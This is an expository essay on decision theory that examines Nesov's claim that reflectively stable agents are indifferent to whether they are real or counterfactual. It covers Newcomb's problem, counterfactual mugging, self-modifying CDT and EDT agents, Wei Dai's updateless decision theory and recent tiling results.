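# Must a reflectively stable agent be indifferent to whether it is real or counterfactual?

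## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome depends on things it does not know or control. One branch deals with agents whose choices others can predict, such as a person of fixed habits or a computer program whose source code others can read. In April 2009, Vladimir Nesov made a strong claim about such agents on LessWrong, an online forum whose members had been arguing about these cases for some time. He wrote, "Agents self-consistent under reflection are counterfactual zombies ..."

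Nesov made the remark in a comment on a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, about the slogan that rationalists should win. *Seq Rerun Rationality is Systematized Winning*, a later thread in which forum members reread the post, dates it to 3 April 2009. Nesov had just sketched a puzzle in which someone offers you $1 only if they predict that you will turn it down. He then added the claim in a single line, without arguing for it.

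Suppose an agent can read and rewrite its own source code and, having looked, sees nothing to gain by changing how it decides. Nesov claims that such an agent chooses as if it made no difference whether it exists or someone is merely working out what it would do if it existed. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and a counterfactual zombie is one that also doesn't exist.

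### The vocabulary

The predictor in these stories is usually Omega, an imagined being that never lies and predicts choices with very high reliability. If Omega tells you that your friend will order the soup, your friend very probably will.

Omega predicts the output of an agent's *decision procedure*, which is the function from inputs to choices that the agent's source code computes. The function is the same whichever run of the code computes it. Two calculators of the same model share a procedure for multiplication, so anyone who knows that procedure can work out what either will display for 7 × 8. Omega might find the output by *simulation*, which means running the procedure. It might also predict the output without running anything, as a chess master can foresee a beginner's blunder without thinking the beginner's thoughts.

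A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does on every input it could receive. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Alice's policy is to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and otherwise to leave him alone. Bob doesn't steal because he can see that this is her policy, so neither the theft nor the beating happens. The theft is a *counterfactual situation*, meaning a situation that does not occur, but where somebody's prediction of what the agent would do in it affects what does occur. This doesn't require a superhuman predictor.

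*Updating* means dropping the possibilities that the evidence rules out before weighing a choice. A card player who sees that the top card is a king stops planning for a queen. Judging a choice *ex ante* means judging it from the standpoint before the evidence comes in, when the card could still be a king or a queen.

Two theories of choice dominate the field. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. For example, it takes an aspirin because aspirin relieves headaches. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on its choosing that act. If people who own dictionaries live longer, an EDT agent that knows nothing else about the matter has a reason to buy a dictionary, even though owning one doesn't lengthen life.

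*Reflective stability* is Nesov's "self-consistency under reflection" under a handier name: an agent has it if, on examining its own source code, it sees no gain in changing how it decides. An agent can fail this test for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the case of someone to whom $100 in a week is worth as much as $200 in two weeks, but who greatly prefers $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. That person knows today that the patience will wear off as the date approaches. A program with the same tastes, given access to its own code, would do well to fix them now, so it is not reflectively stable. (Anyone who has set an early alarm and then hit the snooze button has met the problem.)

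### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem shows how a prediction can link an outcome to a choice that does not cause it. Omega sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both. Omega has since left, and you now choose whether to take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

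A CDT agent takes both boxes, because nothing it does now can change what Omega has already put in the opaque box. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is in that box. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more for any *q*.

An EDT agent asks what each choice would indicate about the box. If Omega is right 99 times in 100, the agent expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 conditional on taking one box. Conditional on taking both, it expects 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box.

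Omega does not have to be nearly infallible for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is Omega Impossible?* considered a predictor with 75% accuracy, for which the same calculation gives $750,000 for one box and $251,000 for both. The two choices break even when the accuracy *a* satisfies 1,000,000*a* = 1,000,000(1 − *a*) + 1,000, which gives 50.05%, so with these stakes the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

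Choosing at random does not help either. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, supposes in a blog post that you take only the opaque box with probability *p*, and that the predictor, foreseeing this, fills the box with the same probability. Your expected payoff is then 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 1, so the best strategy is not random and the original problem remains. Aaronson also describes people, once including himself, who reject the set-up as contradictory because you would have no free will if such a predictor existed, and so would not be choosing at all. Whether or not this objection holds for humans, it has little force for computer programs. A programmer can write a program that picks boxes and another that reads its code and fills the opaque box accordingly, then run both. The box-picking program still has to compute an answer, and some answers earn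 more money than others.

### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the agent that takes one box gets to spend the money. Nesov described a case without that reward in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post from March 2009, a few weeks before the remark about zombies. According to *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post from that July, it caused the biggest controversy the site had yet seen.

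Omega appears, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Omega is telling the truth, and you must decide whether to pay.

| Policy | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
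| Pay if Omega asks | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if Omega asks | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before you know how the coin landed, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of $0. Once you know it came up tails, you count only the tails outcome, where paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. You value money as much as before, so the ranking reverses only because you have stopped counting the heads outcome.

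The same reasoning works for any stakes. Ex ante, an agent should pay when the reward times its probability exceeds the cost times the probability that Omega asks. The coin need not be fair. If it lands heads once in a hundred tosses, paying has an expected value of 0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1, but if it lands heads once in two hundred, paying loses $49.50 on average. Omega need not be perfect either, but then the reward should be multiplied only by how much being willing to pay raises its probability. With a fair coin and accuracy *a*, a payer expects 5,000*a* − 50 dollars and a refuser expects 5,000(1 − *a*), since Omega will sometimes mistake a refuser for a payer. Paying is better when *a* is above 50.5%.

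Nesov's setup excludes the easy reasons for paying. You learn of the game only after the coin has landed, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand under which you lose $1,000 to a third party if you ever refuse Omega its $100. Nesov notes that such a contract would have made paying the cheaper option. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so it lands the same way in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds universe (one in which every possible quantum outcome happens somewhere). You therefore can't justify paying by supposing that some other version of you, just as real, is collecting the $10,000. The deal never recurs and you will not meet Omega again, so you also can't justify paying as a way to gain a good reputation or better luck next time.

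A commenter's attempt at a realistic version shows how much that last stipulation matters. A lottery company comes to your house with two tickets left, $100 each, one of them worth $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, picks the wrong one, and later asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay Bob. But others in the thread replied that you have a long friendship with Bob and want him to keep doing you such favours. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings if he had thought you wouldn't repay him. Replacing Bob with a predictor and removing the friendship and favours takes away most of what made the case easy.

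The remaining argument for paying is the ex ante calculation, but it is unclear whether that still applies to someone who knows how the coin fell. One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega apologises and says it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you had been the sort of person who pays, and to be that sort of person, the commenter argued, you have to pay when the coin does land tails. Another commenter replied that the coin has already landed tails, so handing over $100 does nothing to raise your chance of $10,000. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the same worry in a form that is harder to dismiss. The calculation uses a probability of 0.5 for heads, and it is unclear where an agent that has just learned the coin landed tails would get that number.

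One objection in the thread aims at the prior itself. Imagine No-mega, every bit as honest as Omega, who pays $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega, and who asks them nothing. For all anyone knows there are as many No-megas about as Omegas, in which case a general habit of paying might lose money. A commenter worked out the balance. If a No-mega turns up with probability *p* and an Omega otherwise, paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing 10,000*p*, so an agent should intend to pay only if *p* is below about 33%. (The commenter's own answer was 9/29, or 31%, from entering the cost as a tenth of the reward where Nesov's figures make it a hundredth.)

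The calculation is right, but it applies to a different problem. In Nesov's story, you are already facing Omega, and nobody proposes paying every stranger who claims to be a superintelligence. Still, No-mega raises a problem for defenders of paying, who tell the agent to ignore what it has learned about the coin but let it use what it has learned about Omega. If the agent should choose by its prior probabilities, they need to explain which prior it should use.

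CDT and EDT agents both refuse Omega once they know that the coin came up tails. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, both would have seen the value of agreeing in advance, at least if they were asked early enough and ignored the possibility that they were part of Omega's simulation. This mismatch connects the mugging to reflective stability, because an agent that can foresee it has a motive to rewrite its own code.

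### What "indifferent" could mean

Nesov's sentence has at least three readings, and it is easy to argue for one of them and walk off with another.

*Indifference in output* means that the agent does the same thing whether or not it is real. In this sense the claim is trivially true. Omega predicts what the agent does on hearing that the coin came up tails, and the real agent, if there is one, hears the same thing. The same function with the same input gives the same output, so an agent that keeps its $100 is as indifferent as one that pays. A thermostat is indifferent in this sense too. If it turns the heating on at 18 degrees, any correct forecast of it also has the heating on at 18 degrees.

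An agent cannot get out of this by noticing that it is real if Omega is predicting its real choice. Suppose a green light shines only in the real room. To predict the choice made there, Omega must work out what the agent does with a green light shining, so the inputs match again. The inputs can differ only if Omega predicts the agent's behaviour in a situation other than the one the agent is in, and then the agent can behave differently in the two. None of this gives the agent a reason to choose one output over another.

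*Indifference in weighting* is a stronger condition, under which the agent gives effects that run through its counterfactual situations their full prior weight, even after learning that those situations are not real. Let *w* be the weight that the agent still gives to heads after seeing tails. The value of paying, in dollars, is 10,000*w* − 100(1 − *w*). This is −$100 for an agent that updates, since it has *w* = 0, and $4,950 for an agent that is indifferent in this sense, since it keeps *w* = 0.5.

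But the sum turns positive once *w* passes 1%, so paying in Nesov's original case shows only that an agent gives heads *some* weight. Distinguishing full indifference from a heavy discount requires stakes that are closer together. If the prize is cut to $150, the agent with *w* = 0.5 still pays, for an expected gain of $25, but an agent with *w* = 0.3, which paid when the prize was $10,000, refuses. If reflective stability requires indifference in weighting, it requires the agent to pay here too.

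*Indifference in preference* means that the agent does not mind whether it is real, which is the most natural reading of Nesov's sentence. Paying Omega does not show that an agent has this indifference. Suppose an agent values its own existence at some enormous sum *K*, on top of whatever money it has. In counterfactual mugging the agent exists however the coin falls and whatever it decides, so *K* is added to every outcome. Paying is then worth 4,950 + *K* and refusing is worth *K*, so the difference is still 4,950. An agent can therefore be indifferent in weighting and still care about existing more than about anything else. *K* fails to cancel only when the choice helps determine whether the agent exists, as it does in the $1 puzzle from which Nesov drew his claim.

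The dispute is over weighting and preference, and people have answered the claim in five main ways. On one view, a stable agent would change its code to suit predictions that Omega has yet to make, but has no such reason to honour predictions that Omega made before the agent could do anything about them. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory gives real and counterfactual situations the same standing, because the agent picks the policy that is best by its prior probabilities and follows it whatever it later observes. A third approach, taken for example in *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, starts from doubt about your own position, since you might be inside somebody's prediction now and should act accordingly. Others reject all three views and hold that an agent who knows that it is real and that the coin came up tails should act on that knowledge and keep its $100. Still others make the answer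 depend on what the agent values, since an agent that cares how things go in other worlds has a reason to pay that an agent concerned only with its own world lacks.

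## The view that stability covers only predictions still to be made

The main argument that a stable agent must pay Omega is set on the night before the coin toss. Suppose a CDT agent thinks there is a 1% chance that Omega will offer it the counterfactual mugging tomorrow, on Nesov's terms. Omega would read the agent's source code at nine and toss the coin at noon. The agent can still edit that code tonight.

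If the agent leaves its code alone, it will refuse when Omega asks, because paying at that point would only lose it $100. Omega will see this when it reads the code at nine, so the agent will get nothing on heads either, and the deal is worth $0. If the agent edits its code so that it will pay, Omega will see that instead, and the deal is worth $4,950. With a 1% chance of meeting Omega, the edit is worth $49.50, and the agent should make it if editing costs less than that.

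This argument uses only ordinary causal reasoning, because tonight's edit causes tomorrow's prediction. The agent doesn't have to believe that its choices affect the past, or care about worlds that never happened. So an agent that foresees the deal and would refuse Omega has a reason to change how it decides, and is therefore not reflectively stable.

The same comparison determines how much weight the new version should give to heads after seeing tails. A version that gives heads a weight of 0.3 would refuse to pay $100 for a prize of $150, though tonight that deal looks profitable. A version that gives heads a weight of 0.7 would pay $100 for a prize of $50, which tonight looks like a loss of $25. Only a weight of 0.5 gets every such deal right, so stability requires indifference in weighting for predictions that Omega has yet to make.

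Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2010 that agents following causal decision theory (CDT) and agents following evidential decision theory would both modify themselves if they could. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a reference page that he and others edited, uses Newcomb's problem to show the conflict within a CDT agent. Omega visits at 7:30 and the agent picks its boxes at 8:00. At 7:00 the agent would pay $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it if it takes both boxes, although rewriting its own code would be cheaper. At 8:00, if it unexpectedly gets the chance, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believes that Omega foresaw all this and left the opaque box empty. It then takes both boxes and ends up with $800.

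An EDT agent takes one box here without any threats, but it has the same problem if both boxes are transparent. Once it sees the million, taking the $1,000 as well gives it no new evidence about whether the million is there, so it takes both. Before Omega's visit, it would have preferred to be an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind.

### Predictions made before the rewrite

The CDT agent wants to rewrite itself because of what the rewrite will cause, so its motive covers only predictions that the rewrite can affect. Suppose the agent gets access to its code at 7:00, Omega tosses the coin at 7:45, and any request for money comes at 8:00. Omega might read the code at 7:30, after the rewrite, or it might have read it at 6:30. If Omega read the code at 6:30, let *q* be the probability the agent assigns at 7:00 to Omega having predicted payment.

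| What the new code does at 8:00 | Omega reads the code at 7:30 | Omega read the code at 6:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pays on tails | $4,950 | 5,000*q* − $50 |
| Refuses on tails | $0 | 5,000*q* |

If Omega reads the code at 7:30, it sees the agent's 7:00 edit, so paying is worth $4,950 more in expectation than refusing. If Omega read the code at 6:30, nothing the agent does at 7:00 changes *q*, so refusing is worth $50 more in expectation, whatever *q* is. The agent therefore writes itself a rule to pay Omega unless Omega made its prediction from code that existed before 7:00.

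A good predictor reading the old code at 6:30 can predict this exception, so *q* is close to zero and the agent gets about $0. If the agent were the sort that writes no exception, Omega would have predicted that too, and the deal would have been worth $4,950. Even if the CDT agent knows all this, it leaves the exception in, because it counts only what the edit causes.

According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the resulting agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and collects the million if Omega examines the new agent. If Omega instead examined the original CDT agent and worked out what successor it would write, the successor takes both boxes and collects $1,000. The choice depends on the causal route to the prediction, so the successor also takes both boxes if Omega makes its prediction at 7:30 from a copy of the code made at 6:30, before the 7:00 cut-off. Any further agents that the successor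 builds inherit the same cut-off.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes a case that helps to locate the disagreement. Two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a programmer can alter one of the programs after the copying but before the game. CDT recommends making it defect, and Soares and Fallenstein agree, because the other program will do whatever it was going to do anyway. If instead the programmer is writing the code that both copies will run, making it defect gives each copy 1 instead of 2.

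An agent editing itself at 7:00 treats the edit as if an outside programmer had made it. But the edit is an output of the code that Omega read at 6:30, so Omega has already accounted for it in its prediction. A critic of the cut-off says that the agent should consider this when it edits itself. A causal decision theorist can grant that Omega foresaw the edit and still deny that this gives the agent a reason, since whether the money is on its way is already settled.

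Including the exception makes the rule longer than "pay Omega", but it saves $50 on each deal that Omega predicted before 7:00, so the agent will include it if it is easy to write. If the agent could choose only between always paying and always refusing, it would usually choose to always pay. This gains $4,950 on each deal with a prediction still to come and loses $50 on each of the others, so it is the better rule if the agent expects more than 1% of its deals to be of the first kind. The cut-off therefore depends on the agent's ability to make fine-grained edits to itself.

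The exception can also be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has an agent's source code and a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The agent can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million, and the researcher releases it only if nearly certain that the agent will pay. A CDT agent facing the virus pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. If it can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, it becomes an agent that refuses to pay, and the researcher doesn't release the virus. In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the agent can rewrite itself only after the researcher has the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The CDT agent reasons that rewriting itself can't change what the researcher has already read, so it stays willing to pay. The researcher then releases the virus, and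 the agent pays the $100 million.

The successor's stability is the important fact for Nesov's claim. If the successor reviews its own code at 7:05, it judges the 7:00 exception by a rule under which the exception is an improvement, so it leaves the exception in place. Yet it gives no weight to heads when Omega made its prediction at 6:30. The successor is therefore "self-consistent under reflection" but not indifferent in weighting.

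### Fallenstein's argument

Benja Fallenstein defended this kind of limit in a 2010 LessWrong post, *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory*. Fallenstein accepted that an agent expecting Omega's deal would modify itself to pay, and held that this was the only reason to pay.

After giving up the argument, Fallenstein illustrated it with much higher stakes. Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. It lands heads, and Omega offers you a choice between creating a friendly AI, meaning one that is safe and good for humanity, and destroying humanity. On tails, Omega would have created the friendly AI if it had predicted that you would choose destruction on heads, and would have destroyed humanity otherwise. Judged before the toss, humanity has a 99.9% chance of survival if you are an agent that chooses destruction on heads, and a 0.1% chance if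 you are one that chooses the friendly AI. Anyone who expected this offer and cared about humanity would want to become an agent that chooses destruction.

Now suppose that Omega tossed the coin a million years ago, and that on tails it would also have turned Alpha Centauri purple. You have always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple. So you could never have looked ahead to this offer and thought it worthwhile to become someone who chooses destruction. Whenever you considered it, you would have known that the coin had landed heads and that the new disposition could only get everybody killed.

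There is a good case for this position. Promises and precommitments are useful because at some point the agent benefits from making them. In the overnight case that point is the evening before, so the agent that pays at noon is carrying out a plan it had a reason to make. In the purple star case nobody ever had a reason to make the plan. A defender of choosing destruction has to appeal to what you would have wanted if you had held your present values without knowing the colour of a star, and you were never in that position.

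The case also covers EDT agents, but for a different reason. A CDT agent sees no gain in editing itself to influence a prediction made a million years ago, because the edit can't cause that prediction. An EDT agent can still see a gain after the prediction has been made. If it gets access to its code at 7:00, before learning how the coin falls, then turning itself into a payer is evidence that Omega had predicted at 6:30 that it would pay, and the edit looks worth $4,950. Once it knows that the coin landed tails, it expects the edit only to lose it $100. A comment under the LessWrong post *in defense of anthropically updating edt* describes the corresponding edit as making oneself updateless relative to one's prior at the time of the edit. Alpha Centauri's colour reveals how the coin landed from the start, so there is never a time when the edit looks worthwhile to the EDT agent either.

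An agent could have a motive to become one that chooses destruction in the purple star case if it learned things in an unusual order. Suppose a program gets access to its own code on Monday and its astronomy data on Tuesday. On Monday, it has this motive if it reasons as an EDT agent and takes deals like Omega's seriously. If the astronomy data arrives first, it doesn't. On Fallenstein's 2010 view, there is nothing wrong with this difference, since the two programs had different opportunities. But it is odd for humanity's survival to depend on the order in which a program receives its information.

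### What the theorems cover

Two results bear on what a stable agent must be like, and both are narrower than Nesov's claim. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2016) found that an agent able to edit its own goals will leave them alone if it foresees the effects of its edits and judges the resulting future by its current goals. An agent that judged the future by the goals it would have then might swap its current goals for ones that are easier to satisfy. The result concerns goals rather than predictors, but the CDT agent at 7:00 likewise judges an edit by its own standards at the time of the edit.

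In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study decision procedures more directly. They treat an agent as a series of moments at which it makes a decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the later one. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties. The name comes from the way the properties repeat over time, like floor tiles. Trust always depends on which modifications are available, as it did for the CDT agent that could or could not write an exception.

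Their first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, a version of Wei Dai's updateless theory that picks the whole policy with the highest expected value under the agent's prior. The theorem assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's expected value depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. For any policy that includes self-editing, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without editing, by acting from the start as the edited agent would have acted. The two policies have the same expected value by fairness, so the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself. No theorem of this kind could hold without some such assumption, because Omega might fine every agent that leaves its code alone.

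That proof is short because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never relies on a later decision it can't foresee. Dai's earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but leads to coordination failures. Demski and colleagues imagine an experimenter who asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. Pressing green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent thinks the chance that its other choice is green is less than one in three, it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

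To show that UDT 1.0 tiles, Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that such failures don't occur. Their most developed theorem assumes the agent knows only that its later actions will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, not which actions they will be. But it also requires that each edit change only one response to one observation, and that the agent value its best future choice at least as highly as it would if it had already found that choice. They compare this last condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present the results as mathematical sketches and regard the restrictions on self-modification as severe.

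Even with the assumptions granted, the theorems of Demski and colleagues show only that an agent is stable if it is updateless in one of these ways. Nesov made the opposite inference, that an agent is indifferent if it is stable. Other kinds of stable agent may exist, and the CDT agent's successor appears to be one.

The theorems also place no condition on where the prior comes from. Suppose an agent takes everything it believes at 7:00, including the colour of Alpha Centauri, and uses those beliefs as its prior from then on. It satisfies the definition of UDT 1.1 with that prior. If fairness holds, the first theorem applies, so the agent has no wish to edit itself, and in the purple star case it chooses the friendly AI. The formalism does not represent time explicitly, so it does not distinguish this agent from one whose prior dates from before it knew anything.

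### Whether the cut-off is arbitrary

Suppose two copies of the same CDT agent get access to their own code, one at 6:00 and the other at 7:00, and Omega reads both at 6:30. By 8:00 the two have the same values and information and are playing the same game, but the first pays on tails and the second refuses. The first can expect $4,950 and the second about $0. Arbital says that the moment of rewriting has "magical significance" for such an agent, and it is hard to see why that moment should matter so much to an agent that cares only about money.

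A defender can answer that starting dates often matter. Someone who begins saving at 40 will probably retire poorer than someone who began at 20, but beginning at 40 isn't inconsistent. The cases differ because Omega set the agent's reward at 6:30 according to what the agent would do at 8:00, and nobody paid the saver at 20 according to what they would do at 40. Causal decision theorists and their critics disagree about whether this link gives the agent a reason, so the comparison with saving doesn't resolve their dispute.

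The defender has a better answer in the definition of stability. An agent that looks for a gain in rewriting itself has to judge the gain by some standard, and if the standard is the agent's own, the successor passes. It does earn less from predictions made at 6:30, but only someone who judges from before 6:30 would call this a defect in its code, and the successor has no reason to judge from there. (Philosophers have a related dispute about agents who come to grief only because they cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against excusing a decision rule on that ground.)

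One could tighten the definition by requiring an agent to have been stable for as long as it has existed. The cut-off is then much less arbitrary, because it moves from the last rewrite to the agent's beginning, and the copies that got their code at 6:00 and 7:00 both fail the test. But this doesn't help with the purple star, because Omega's coin is still older than the agent, and an agent that began with the relevant astronomy in its memory never lacked the evidence. Such an agent would choose destruction only if it also followed the principle that it should choose as it would have wanted to before it existed or knew anything. That principle might be right, but it doesn't follow from the agent having no wish to rewrite itself.

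An earlier standpoint is also not always better. Demski and colleagues alter the mugging so that Omega tosses a coin of unknown bias several times in front of you before the deciding toss, then asks for $10 if the coin lands on one side and offers $100 if it lands on the other. Suppose the early tosses suggest a 95% chance of the side on which Omega asks for money. If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, agreeing to pay is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, and even an updateless agent refuses. If the prediction averages over all the tosses you might have seen, the updateless agent pays regardless of which ones it saw. The agent should set aside the evidence that Omega's prediction does not depend on, and no date in the agent's history determines which evidence that is.

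Going back too far creates a different problem for agents with limited computing power, because their early beliefs are poor until they have had time to think. Demski and colleagues note that in a leading formal model of such agents the earliest beliefs "can be almost anything", so an agent that relied on them would be acting on more or less random opinions. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post on the same difficulty, considers a mugging in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin. The agent has to set aside enough of what it has worked out to be willing to pay, but if it sets aside too much, it no longer understands the deal Omega is offering.

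## The view that real and counterfactual situations count alike

A CDT agent has a reason to rewrite itself because it expects to stop giving weight to the heads case once it sees tails. An agent that kept giving weight to that case would have no reason to rewrite itself. Wei Dai described such an agent in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that combined ideas from the forum's debates about Omega with some of Dai's own. The theory later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

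Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program that has access to its own source code, S, and to an input, X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. The program has to choose an output, Y. It can't find the right output by running S, because the question is what S should be. So it has to compare what would follow if S returned Y on input X with what would follow if S returned some other output, Z.

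Some of the consequences are in other programs, because any program that runs S on X gets Y back, and so does any program that runs different code which always agrees with S. Dai treats the physical universe as a *world program* that contains S. If the agent isn't sure which program describes its universe, it works with a list of candidates.

### The algorithm

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, more formally. Besides S, X and Y, it has four ingredients:

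- a list of world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on;
- the *execution histories* of each program, which are complete records of the ways it might run (E stands for a combination of histories, one for each program on the list);
- a utility function U, which gives a value to every such combination;
- a "mathematical intuition" M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on input X.

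On receiving X, the agent computes the following sum over all combinations E for each possible output Y, and returns the output with the highest total:

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum of how well each program turns out, and the weights are the prior probabilities of the programs. Dai doesn't explain how the mathematical intuition works and calls the problem open. (It has to say what would happen if a fixed program returned something it doesn't in fact return, which raises difficulties of its own.)

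Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short Python program. With the coin the same way up as in Nesov's story, it looks like this:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails" and S("tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads" and predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program runs S to see whether the agent pays. If it lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "tails". The agent values each outcome by its final balance in dollars and gives heads and tails a weight of 0.5 each. Suppose it now receives the input "tails" and is certain that Omega predicts correctly.

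| What S returns on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | 100 |

The agent pays, and its expected gain over refusing is $4,950, as in the ex ante calculation. If the agent is less sure of Omega, it has to examine the prediction function and estimate how closely the function's results follow S. It still pays as long as it thinks Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

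The agent uses the input "tails" only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. It never tries to determine whether the coin really landed tails, or whether the current run of S is happening in front of Omega or inside Omega's prediction. A Bayesian agent would set the probability of heads to zero and scale up the other probabilities, but UDT does not update this way.

The agent can still ignore worlds that its choice doesn't affect. Suppose there is a third program in which the coin is lost and Omega leaves. The agent has $100 there whatever S returns on "tails", so this world adds the same amount to the value of paying and of refusing. The agent would therefore make the same choice if it ignored this world or updated on evidence that ruled it out. Updating and not updating can lead to different choices only when the evidence rules out a world that the choice still affects through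 a prediction.

### How an updateless agent learns

Dai's second example shows that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn.

The balls can come out in 3,628,800 orders. The agent's answer after seeing one red ball affects its score only in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with red. The second ball is red in 806,400 of these and white in the other 1,008,000, so answering 4/9 gives the best average score. Bayes' rule gives the same number. As far as its score is concerned, the agent has learned from the first ball, because it chose its answer for the situation in which that ball is red.

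Martín Soto (2024) makes the same point about updateless agents in general in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Such an agent can let a later action depend on later information unless it expects, based on its prior, that the dependence would do more harm than good, for instance because other agents could exploit it.

### Which indifference follows

An agent that runs Dai's algorithm is indifferent in weighting. The weights on heads and tails are part of U, which doesn't depend on the agent's input. Every program on the list has an execution history, so M only has to specify how each program would run, not which of them is real. Seeing tails therefore can't lower the weight of heads. But this indifference follows from how Dai wrote the theory, so it gives no independent reason to think that a stable agent must be indifferent.

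The agent can care whether it is real, because U can rank histories by anything that happens in them, including whether the agent exists. Suppose Omega changes the prize. It still asks for $100 on tails, but on heads it creates the agent only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. An agent that values its existence at *K* dollars gains 0.5*K* − 50 by paying, so it pays if *K* is above 100. An agent that doesn't care whether it exists refuses. Both run the same algorithm and give heads the same weight, but they choose differently because they value existence differently.

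Dai also suggests a setting in which nothing would be merely counterfactual. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai thinks a general decision theory should cover all these structures by default, since nobody can rule the proposal out. If Tegmark is right, the agent that pays Omega is helping someone who exists. But UDT doesn't need him to be right, because an agent that gives heads a weight of 0.5 pays even if it is certain that the coin landed heads nowhere.

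### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai proposed UDT 1.1 to fix the coordination failures of UDT 1.0. Suppose an experimenter copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. Copy 1 considers what would follow if the program S returned A on input 1, but that depends on what S returns on input 2, which UDT 1.0 treats as a separate decision. If each copy expects the other to choose as it does, neither choice looks better, and they may well both choose A.

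UDT 1.1 chooses a complete mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, which is to say a policy. M(*f*, E) is now the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S implemented *f*, and the agent looks for the mapping with the highest value of

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E)

The copying game has four possible mappings from numbers to letters. The two that give both copies the same letter earn nothing, and the other two earn $10 each. Both copies run the same search and break the tie the same way, so they choose the same mapping, and each then looks up the letter for its own number.

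As McAllister points out, this calculation doesn't depend on any input, so an agent that remembers the winning mapping never has to calculate expected utility again. In counterfactual mugging only the output on "tails" matters, so both versions pay. The drawback of UDT 1.1 is the size of the search. With two possible outputs, there are 1,024 mappings for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty. A realistic agent could receive far more inputs.

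### Who is choosing

Handing over $100 for the sake of somebody who doesn't exist can seem perverse, but holders of the updateless view often reply that this misdescribes who is choosing. Suppose two exact copies of you sit in identical rooms, seeing and doing the same things. Once you know all the physical facts, there seems to be nothing left to find out about which of them is really you. On this view, you should think of yourself as whatever the two copies have in common.

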